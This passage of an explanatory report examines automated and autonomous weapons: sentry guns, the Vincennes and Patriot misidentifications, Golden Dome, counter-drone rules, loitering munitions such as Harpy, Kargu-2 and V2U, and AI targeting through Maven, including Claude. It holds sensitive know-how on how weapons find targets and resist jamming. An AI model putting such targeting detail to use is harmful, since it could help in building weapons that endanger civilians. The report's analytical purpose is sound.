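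Sentry guns use much of this sequence against people. Boulanin and Verbruggen found three models: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech, which has guarded the boundary with Gaza. Their cameras and infrared sensors mainly detect heat and movement, so the guns cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

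People disagree about how autonomous the guns are, partly because a gun may be designed to do more by itself than its users allow. The SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech reportedly only alert an operator, who takes over, speaks to the person detected through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to shoot. DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II to speak to people and decide whether to shoot by itself. Prospective customers worried about mistakes, so the company added three modes, one of which needs no human supervision. DODAAM says all its customers use the mode in which an operator enters a password and gives the command to fire.

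If DODAAM is right, the Super aEgis II could work as an autonomous weapon, but its owners have chosen not to use it that way. The word "can" in the Pentagon's definition supports classifying the gun by its capability. Outsiders can't easily check its settings, and an owner could change them.

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that South Korea never fielded the guns in the DMZ, the buffer zone between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. This contradicts a 2010 *Stars and Stripes* headline that put armed robots "on DMZ".

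The argument for automatic fire is much weaker for sentry guns than for missile defence. The Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a person 3 km away in daylight. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s would take about 36 minutes to cover that distance, which gives an operator ample time to look, warn them and wait for an answer. A gun might still have to react quickly to someone who appears nearby, but that is a reason to place sensors farther out before removing the operator.

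### The Vincennes: accurate data, mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a timeline that combines the ship's computer tapes with crew testimony, so readers can compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew believed.

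The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. Impact came 7 minutes 8 seconds after detection, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

Aegis recorded only one kind of transponder signal from the aircraft, Mode III, which airliners use. But an operator reported a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had aimed the IFF equipment at the area around the airfield, and it didn't follow the airliner automatically. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested in his review of the inquiry that it might have picked up another aircraft. The F-14 label spread through the control room. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR",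 meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The crew then got the altitude wrong. The tapes show a steady climb, but several crew members reported or remembered a descent, some to about 7,800 feet. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of falling altitude. The airliner was at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing when the first missile left the ship. Crowe wrote that the investigators could not satisfactorily explain the error. Two crew members on the Sides, a nearby US warship, recalled identifying the aircraft as a pilgrimage flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his own ship.

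Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data was accurate, and noted that nobody had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. In his view the crew's errors were probably not decisive, because without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". This deserves some scepticism. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe himself had wrongly told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its usual corridor. He still recommended redesigning the displays and examining a way to show on the large screen whether a contact was ascending or descending.

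The Vincennes had a human in the loop throughout, including the person who pressed the button authorising the launch. The crew believed one another's reports when the computer had better information, so their error was not automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily.

### Patriot: nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its classified inquiry into Patriot's performance in Iraq in 2003. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success.

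This is better evidence than a manufacturer's claim, although several members of the board's task force worked for defence contractors (none for Raytheon, which makes Patriot). The board thought the Iraqi missiles were fairly easy targets in some ways, because they were slow and did not break up in flight, but their short range and the large areas to defend made them harder to stop.

Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one.

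The board identified three main weaknesses. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars and command posts were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and crews had learned to trust the software.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. The two mistaken shootdowns were roughly 0.005% of those flights, but 18% of Patriot's eleven targets (nine missiles and two aircraft). When real targets are rare, a classifier can be right almost every time and still produce a large share of false ones. The board noted that batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny chance of failure on each observation could be fatal.

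SpaceNews fairly paraphrased the summary as finding that Patriot had "too much autonomy", but the board added that heavy missile attacks would require such a procedure. It objected to using the procedure when there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The board recommended more operator control, but the Vincennes case shows why this would not have been enough by itself. An operator whose screen labels a fighter as a missile needs some other way to check, such as a working IFF system or a link to another radar. Without one, the operator has only the system's own information when deciding whether to approve a shot.

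### Golden Dome and lasers

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would connect radars, satellites and weapons across the United States. Hegseth announced its first milestone test on 24 June 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026), he said a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously" found and destroyed drones and cruise missiles with the help of directed energy (lasers or microwaves).

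Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, gave a more restrained account in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). He said the first two large tests were designed to validate command software and new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June at White Sands in New Mexico and was probably the test that Hegseth watched. These functions rate as demonstrated. Neither man said how many targets there were or whether they used jamming or decoys, and it is unclear from the word "autonomously" whether anyone approved the shots.

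The planned shield is far larger than anything in those tests. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing weapons. It would protect against an attack on the country's leaders or a limited strike by a rogue state, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Directed energy would come in a second stage in 2035, because he does not consider it ready. This is compatible with Hegseth's claim, since a laser may destroy a drone on a test range years before it can defend a city.

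Interceptors in orbit are also years from use. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies $3.2 billion for prototypes. Executive Gov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that flight tests should start in 2027, a final test against a missile should follow in 2029, and purchases could begin in 2030.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a shield meeting Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, compared with Guetlein's estimate of about $185 billion through 2035. The shield in the office's estimate has some 7,800 satellites and could fully repel an attack by a country such as North Korea. A massed Russian or Chinese attack might still overwhelm it, according to Gândul's *Pentagonul a finalizat cu succes primul test al sistemului „Golden Dome”*. The 4% leak in the layer example would let through 4 missiles out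 of 100 but 40 out of 1,000, and some could carry nuclear warheads.

Like the drone programmes, Golden Dome depends heavily on the stalled reconciliation bill. The administration asked for $400 million in the regular budget and about $17 billion through reconciliation. Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion in regular money instead, according to MeriTalk. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that their committee thinks reliance on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success. Deputy director Marcia Holmes replied that work was continuing with money already committed from 2026 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). Gibson wants bigger and more complex tests over the next year, but they need 2027 funds. Independent results may also be harder to obtain, since Hegseth has moved to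 limit the Pentagon office that evaluates weapons.

A laser can leave a person more time to decide because its beam arrives almost instantly, but it must usually stay on one spot for several seconds, and its range is short. Suppose the same 900 m/s missile faces a laser that works at up to 5 km and needs 3 seconds to destroy a target. The missile takes about 17 seconds to come within range. After 8 seconds of tracking, a person has nearly 9 left, compared with 4 in the earlier example. But once in range, the missile hits in under 6 seconds, so if two arrive together, the laser has time to destroy only one. Cloud and dust would shorten the laser's range and leave even less time. Lasers look more promising against slow, cheap drones, where their main attraction is price. Guetlein has said that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work in the long run.

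### Counter-drone defences at home

Small drones make classification harder. Phalanx ignores objects below a minimum speed, which works well against missiles, but many drones are slow. If a crew lowers the minimum, light aircraft, friendly drones and perhaps birds may qualify as targets. A defence can add cameras, radio detectors and transponder checks, and it can jam a drone's radio link instead of shooting. But jamming won't stop a drone that no longer needs its link, and it may disrupt other users of the same frequencies.

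The Pentagon has been giving commanders more power to act against drones over the United States. Guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets base commanders respond to a drone before it crosses the perimeter (Smith, 2026, *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*).

Hegseth signed a further memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main provisions. Lawyers should generally finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues. An official who rejects a request must sign an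 explanation. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the applicant is expected to notify Hegseth's office.

In corrected guidance dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. The correction was narrow, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. It removed references to a deputy general counsel, including a line about that lawyer's help in coordinating reviews before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel.

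The memo is about how quickly equipment reaches a base, and it does not authorise a system to fire by itself. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the Pentagon's October announcement of the memo, states that existing rules for operational use still apply. Still, the memo gives the official concerned more to lose by refusing, and it relies on someone recognising when a new location creates a new risk. A system that was safe at a remote desert base may be much less safe beside a busy airport, where nearly everything in the sky is harmless. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that federal agencies signed a separate agreement to that effect in November. The Patriot figures suggest that a practical test of that promise is how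 often a system mistakes a harmless aircraft for a threat, counted over every aircraft it detects as well as every drone it stops.

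## How do autonomous weapons find targets, and where have they been used?

An offensive autonomous weapon has to search for its target, usually among many objects it must not attack, whereas an automated defence waits for something to approach. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen could identify only four operational loitering munitions able to find targets without an operator from launch to impact, all of them Israeli. Reports of autonomous attacks have since come from several wars, but the evidence that a machine chose the target is usually much weaker than the evidence that a drone hit it.

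### Four ways of finding a target

The oldest method uses the target's own transmissions. An air-defence radar has to send out radio signals, and a weapon with a suitable receiver can follow them back to the antenna. The crew of a Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting drone, sets its search area and route before launch. When the drone reaches the area, it turns on its seeker and looks for radars. A later version, the Harpy NG, can store several sets of target priorities and move on to a secondary target if the preferred one is missing. Radar crews can switch off their radars until a missile has passed, but a drone can wait overhead for hours, so they must either keep the radars off or risk an attack.

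Other weapons compare sensor data with stored signatures, which describe each kind of target by features such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine. Engineers have built target recognition software this way since the 1970s. People decide beforehand what counts as a target, and the weapon only checks for a match. It cannot learn new signatures during a mission. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that such software works reliably in good weather against a plain background, but makes many more false detections in bad weather or a cluttered scene.

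To train a vision model, developers show a neural network many labelled images, instead of writing a fixed description of each target, and adjust the network until it labels new images correctly. This method was still experimental in weapons in 2017, but Ukrainian companies now sell it for cheap drones. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, software from the company ZIR System can tell infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks apart, and lock on to a target from 1 km away. People choose the training images and the kinds of object that the weapon may attack. The model then classifies the objects in view, using a rule that nobody wrote and that its developers may find hard to explain.

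Software can also follow an object without recognising it. Russia's cheap Molniya drone does this for terminal guidance. An operator selects a moving patch that stands out from its background, and the drone tracks it without identifying whether it is a tank or a tractor.

A swarm spreads the search over many drones, each of which still needs a way to recognise a target. The commander sets the task, the area and the limits, and software assigns drones to search and attack. A central computer can do this quickly, but it needs a lot of radio capacity, and the swarm fails if jamming cuts the connection. Drones can instead vote or bid for tasks among themselves, which uses less capacity but may take several rounds. In the loosest arrangement, each drone reacts to its neighbours, as birds in a flock do. This can work without radio contact, but the commander has little ability to redirect the group.

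| Method | What people fix beforehand | What the weapon settles later |
|---|---|---|
| Radar homing | Area, route, order of priority | Which transmitter to attack, and when |
| Signature matching | Area, stored signatures | Whether an object matches |
| Trained vision model | Training images, kinds of target, area | Which object in view is a target |
| Swarm | Task, area, limits | Which drone searches where, and which attacks |
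| Terminal guidance, for comparison | The particular target | How to reach it |

### Why jamming favours onboard autonomy

A jammer transmits powerful noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, which drowns out the pilot's commands and the drone's video. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and cover larger areas with bigger ones. A pilot steering by camera may lose the drone in the last seconds of its flight. If software has locked on to the target from 1 km away, the drone is already on course when it enters the jammed area and no longer needs the pilot.

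Hills and buildings also block a drone's radio signal as it descends, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. CSIS puts the lag between drone and pilot at two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 64 km/h moves 36 to 53 metres. Software on the drone avoids this lag by reacting directly to the camera image.

An army can also keep the pilot and avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its operator with a fibre-optic cable, but the cable adds weight, so the drone can carry less explosive and fly for less time. Satellite navigation also depends on radio signals that can be jammed, so some long-range drones navigate by comparing their camera's view with stored images of the terrain.

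Each of these pressures makes people decide earlier. A pilot with a good link can choose a target and reconsider until impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot has to choose before the drone reaches the jammed area. If the army removes the link, there is nothing to jam, but people must make all their decisions before launch and nobody can call off the attack.

### Harpy and Harop

The Harpy is the clearest example of a fielded autonomous weapon because it operates only autonomously. The Harop, a later drone based on it, can also operate with a human in the loop. The operator watches through the drone's cameras and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that users seemed to reserve the autonomous mode for radars and to prefer human control for targets such as armoured vehicles. This makes sense because a military radar has a distinctive signal,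 while an armoured vehicle can be confused with a civilian one, such as a bus, when seen from above.

Azerbaijan used the Harop drone against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six targets, including artillery, air defences, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. The Harop therefore rates as confirmed in combat, but a human was reportedly in the loop, so these strikes are not evidence of autonomous attack. The Harpy's autonomous mode rates as fielded. A higher rating would require a documented strike on a particular radar, and there is none from the 2016 fighting.

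Germany, Britain and the United States could have had such weapons long ago. All three began developing loitering munitions with a fully autonomous mode, then cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy over letting a machine choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. Israel leads this field partly because other armed forces were less willing to buy such weapons.

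### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people concerns the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in March 2020, and depends on a few lines in a 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The ICRC's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces them. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating fighters "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", as well as by other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...", which it thought amounted to "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

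The "or" in the panel's wording means that ordinary remotely piloted aircraft may have carried out any particular attack. "Remotely engaged" suggests that an operator was involved. "Programmed to attack" describes how the weapons had been set up, which may not be how they worked on the day. The panel added that the retreating forces had suffered "significant casualties", but a news article in the ICRC case points out that the panel did not say outright that the autonomous systems had killed anyone.

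The panel's members were independent experts, which makes their report better evidence than a sales brochure. But they described the attack only briefly in a 548-page document, and the UN declined to comment, according to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database. KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, noted that operators can also fly the Kargu-2 manually and that the drone "purports" to use machine learning. The more careful coverage treated the claim as unconfirmed. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said the attack would be the first use of such weapons in war "if confirmed". *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), opens by announcing the age of autonomous warfare, then adds "Or so it would seem."

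STM says an operator carries out the Kargu-2's strikes. Public evidence does not show whether anyone approved the targets in Libya, so this report classes autonomous attack by the Kargu-2 as claimed rather than confirmed.

### Ukraine's guided drones

Terminal guidance is much better documented. A Ukrainian pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed and flips a switch. The software marks the target with a box and steers the drone into it. With the VGI-9, a widely used system, the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives, for example towards thinner armour. A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. These are semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop. The technology has been fielded, and many Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers have described its use in combat.

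CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, but these figures are uncertain because they come from interviews. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, which makes them more credible than one manufacturer's claim, but some of those companies sell drones or software. A trial would provide better evidence if the same crews flew guided and unguided drones at similar targets, under similar jamming, and recorded every launch.

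Guidance probably helps ordinary pilots more than experts. In the same paper, front-line operators put the success rate at 10 to 15% for most missions and 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots. If guidance brings everyone to 75%, an ordinary pilot's success rate rises at least fivefold, while an expert's rises by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Guidance would then largely substitute for skill, which fits CSIS's finding that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

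The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Terminal guidance cannot help a drone that crashes or loses its link before the pilot has seen a target. If 40 out of 100 drones fail at that stage, even perfect guidance limits the overall success rate to 60%. A rate of 70 to 80% must therefore either exclude many early losses or include the benefit of other aids, such as the VGI-9's cruise control, which holds a drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area. "Success" is also loosely defined, because operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" distance of the chosen point, and it may disable a tank without destroying it.

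CSIS also reports that crews often need only one or two guided drones per target, down from eight or nine. These counts may restate the success rates rather than add separate evidence, since a crew needs about seven attempts on average at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

Long range does not imply much autonomy either. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It can fly parts of its route by itself, but an operator mostly controls the final approach by hand. One operator described getting a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission that set out the flight minute by minute. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how operators stay in contact with a drone so far away.

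### Lancet, Molniya and V2U

Zala has credited its Lancet drones with hitting fast-moving targets such as Ukrainian naval drones, and some of the upgrades would suit that task. Ukrainian specialists doubted that the final approach in one filmed strike was autonomous, because the drone manoeuvred more like one flown by a human pilot. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also cites an interview with a Lancet operator, who said he could switch on a feature called "Ira" to refine the final approach. Normally a reconnaissance drone finds a possible target and a ground station selects it. The Lancet's combat use as a semi-autonomous weapon is confirmed, and its terminal guidance rates as fielded, but the evidence does not support describing it as a drone that finds its own targets.

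The Molniya matters more because Russia uses it in larger numbers. Its makers fit basic lock-on to every mass-produced version, and the drone initially cost around $300, compared with an estimated $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and roughly 400 Lancets. These figures don't measure how often pilots used the lock-on, but simple tracking of a target that a person has chosen is probably the most common form of weapon autonomy on the Russian side too.

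The V2U is the best-supported case of a drone that selects its own targets in war. Ukrainian military intelligence stated that it could "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* reported that operators could also take manual control of the drone described at that time, through a mobile-phone connection. CSIS writes that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link, but did carry a computer powerful enough for image recognition.

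This finding is significant because nobody can approve a target in flight if the drone cannot receive the approval. As with the Kargu-2, the lack of a link does not prove autonomy by itself, since people could have chosen a particular building before launch. The drone reportedly runs a network trained to recognise vehicles, buildings and human activity, which would be less useful for flying to a fixed point. It is therefore plausible that the drone searches for targets, though this does not prove what happened in a particular attack.

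CSIS describes one incident in which drones seem to have selected their own target. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked. But Ukraine had not yet recovered any V2U without a modem, and those it intercepted over the next two months still had one, so an operator might have redirected the drones.

The evidence that V2U drones operate as a swarm is weaker. They fly in groups of six or seven with distinctive markings on their wings, and CSIS suggests that they use their cameras to track one another by these markings, though it acknowledges that this is an inference. If so, the drones would be using the flock-like form of coordination, which requires no radio.

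Several writers have been cautious about the V2U. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* warned that there was "likely a lot of nuance" in the Ukrainian assessment. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* found no independent confirmation that the drone was an AI-enabled weapon. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reached the conclusion stated in its title, but it appeared a week before Hubina's article and predates the wreckage without modems. The V2U's use in combat is confirmed, but its ability to choose targets is still only a claim. The physical evidence for that claim is unusually good, though nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. The summary of CSIS's paper on Russia is right to say that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous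 system.

### Israeli swarms and the difference between many drones and a swarm

Press reports in mid-2021 said the Israeli military had used a swarm of small drones to locate militants in Gaza that May. It may have been the first use of a swarm in war, but the public accounts do not establish how the drones divided the search, whether software assigned targets, or which steps a person approved. Several drones under one control station look much like a swarm from the ground, even if each has its own pilot. Coordinated targeting by Israeli swarms is therefore claimed but not confirmed.

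Demonstrations elsewhere are easier to assess. In 2016 the US military released 103 Perdix micro-drones from three fighter jets for a surveillance test, and the US Navy had 13 boats under one supervisor surround and harass a vessel. These tests showed that a group can coordinate without a pilot for each machine, but not that it can do so while an enemy sends false signals or puts out decoys. More recently, one operator controlled over 200 drones in a demonstration mentioned by Vision of Humanity, the website of a think tank that publishes an annual peace index.

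Ukraine had only run small experiments with drone swarms when CSIS examined its programmes. The Russian drone manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no verifiable evidence that it had fielded one, and Ukrainian military personnel could not confirm their use. CSIS considers the lack of evidence significant because Russia readily tries unfinished weapons in combat.

### LUCAS against Iran

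The United States first used its Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS) drone in combat on 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. The Arizona company SpektreWorks builds the drone, which is modelled on Iran's Shahed-136 and costs about $35,000. Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026) called it an "autonomous kamikaze drone" and listed command centres, air defences, launch sites and airfields among the operation's targets. That list covers the whole operation and does not identify what the drones hit. A military spokesman declined to say how many the United States had launched, according to DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’*.

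"Autonomous" probably refers mainly to navigation. US Central Command's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) says the drones "are designed to operate autonomously", but does not mention target selection. Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* places LUCAS in a family of fairly simple drones that follow a pre-programmed flight path. The drone's likely speed also suggests that "autonomous" refers to navigation. SpektreWorks' near-identical target drone cruises at about 100 km/h, so a 500 km flight would take about five hours. A truck-mounted missile launcher may have moved by then, but an airfield or factory will still be there, and the drone needs only its coordinates.

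*What is LUCAS?* (Mishra, 2026) reports that a US official said LUCAS was capable of "autonomous coordination" in swarms while human operators stayed in the decision-making loop. Such coordination is possible, but the published accounts of the strikes contain no evidence of it.

Later reports help confirm that the drone was used in the war, but not what it achieved. *The American Shahed* (Prentis, 2026) reported in July that Central Command had used one-way attack drones in the air and at sea. The headline called this a first, which contradicts the February announcement unless it meant the sea drones. In October the Iranian army claimed to have shot down a LUCAS over Bandar Abbas, and Iranian state television published a photograph of what it described as the wreckage. The United States had not confirmed the loss when *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) reported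 the claim, but both sides agree that LUCAS drones have flown against Iran. The drone's use in combat is rated as confirmed and its swarming as claimed, but there is no clear claim that it selects targets.

### How many casualties involve autonomous targeting?

Ukrainian officials and Western analysts often attribute most casualties at the front in Ukraine to drones, with some estimates at 70% or more. These estimates are rough and rely heavily on information from the armies doing the fighting. People fly most of these drones by hand, so the estimates don't measure casualties from autonomous weapons.

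In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it bought that year. Suppose it launched 100,000 drones in these proportions, and 75% of the 500 AI-enhanced drones hit their targets but only 15% of the others did. The AI-enhanced drones would make 375 hits and the others 14,925. Although they would be five times as likely to hit, the AI-enhanced drones would account for only about 2.5% of the hits, and pilots would have chosen the targets in nearly all cases.

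That share has probably grown since, because lock-on has spread to the Molniya and Ukraine has bought more guidance kits. The share of casualties from strikes on targets selected by software must be smaller still. CSIS gives no total for V2U launches, so any percentage would be a guess. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups cited growing reports that autonomous weapons "are already being tested, integrated, and deployed". That is true of the Harpy and probably of the V2U, but neither case shows that such weapons cause a large share of the war's deaths.

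### The military case

Military planners want drones partly to keep their own people out of danger. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that using a drone instead of a service member to defend a front-line position "saves life". Long range also helps keep crews safe. FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm* gives LUCAS a range of 804 km. The JDAM, a guidance kit for ordinary bombs, has an official range of about 24 km, so an aircraft has to carry the bomb close to the target. These are good arguments for uncrewed weapons, but they do not require a machine to choose the target, because a remotely piloted drone also protects the soldier at the front.

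Autonomy could also protect drone pilots if an army needed fewer of them or if they spent less time within the enemy's reach. Ukraine has a particular reason to want this because Russia has far more soldiers. So far, Ukraine's guided drones need a pilot to find the target, but they save pilots' time through shorter training and fewer repeat attacks. Freeing most pilots would require swarms or drones that search by themselves, and those have the weakest combat record.

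Resistance to jamming is the best-supported benefit. Ukraine and Russia both put lock-on into cheap drones, where they have good reason to leave out parts that add cost without helping. Russia went further and removed the modem from later versions of its V2U drone, presumably because it valued immunity to jamming more than an operator's chance to intervene. This protects only against radio jamming. Fog, darkness, camouflage and decoys can still defeat a camera, and the later discussion of testing and failure covers the results.

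The argument from precision is only partly convincing. ZIR System's software reportedly strikes within about 90 cm, while the VGI-9 cannot guarantee a hit on a chosen part of a vehicle. Both claims concern aim at a target that a pilot has confirmed, and better aim should mean fewer stray explosions. They are weak evidence of whether software would pick the right target. The little combat evidence on target selection is not encouraging. Users of the Harop reportedly kept a person in control when the target was a vehicle. If CSIS's account of May 2025 is correct and no operator intervened, seven V2Us switched from their mission to attacking a place where there were civilians.

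## How is AI used to select targets and advise commanders?

Armed forces are known to use software that recommends targets to people, but there is little public proof that drones choose their own targets in war. The largest known example of such software is the Maven Smart System, which the US data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven is a decision-support system, so a person still decides whether to attack.

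### One target's path through Maven

Maven first merges the military's records of a place, such as a satellite photograph of a truck beside a warehouse and drone footage of the same yard an hour later. The system receives more than 179 data feeds, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026). Merging helps because one sensor may show the truck and another may pick up its radio, but a report with a slightly wrong location can be attached to the wrong building.

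Software then flags objects of military interest. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, says the software can identify vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, among other things. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the success rate of object identification at roughly 60%. If that is right, a flag is a reason to look more closely but not nearly enough to justify an attack.

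Maven then adds the truck to a list of possible targets, ranks them by importance and provides their coordinates. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Maven also recommends a weapon for each strike, based on current stocks and past performance against similar targets. It reportedly uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike as well. An officer may therefore see a target, a location, a weapon and a legal argument together, all of which depend on the original identification of the truck.

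Finally, a person approves or rejects the proposal. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter suggests that this review can become cursory. He was sceptical at first but came to trust the system, and was soon clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why it had flagged them. He is only one soldier, and other people may have reviewed the targets he accepted before any strike. But they may have assumed that he had already checked them.

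### From drone video to 100,000 users

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to label objects in drone imagery. According to Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, the US military used earlier versions of the current system during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan and to support Israel after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described the contract as extending Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to $1.3 billion.

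Maven's use has grown rapidly since then. It had over 20,000 military users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to a senior Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that every combatant command was using it by March. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October. The user totals do not show how many people work on targets, because Maven also provides a shared map and tracks supplies. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, now wants to extend such work to procurement and supply chains.

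Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that brings stable, long-term funding. The Pentagon has also asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones.

The software has also begun to inform commanders' decisions sooner than one of its pioneers expected. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Targeting, Used in US Airstrikes, is Just The Beginning* (2024), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, predicted that the military would need five years to feel comfortable letting AI recommend the best weapon or the order in which to strike targets. Two years later, the press reported that Maven was recommending both in Iran.

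### What language models add

A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Image-recognition software can find a tank in a photograph, while a language model can pick out which of hundreds of intelligence reports mention the tank's unit and draft a summary for the commander. The Pentagon began adding Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, to Maven in late 2024. Staff used it to propose targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence from the field.

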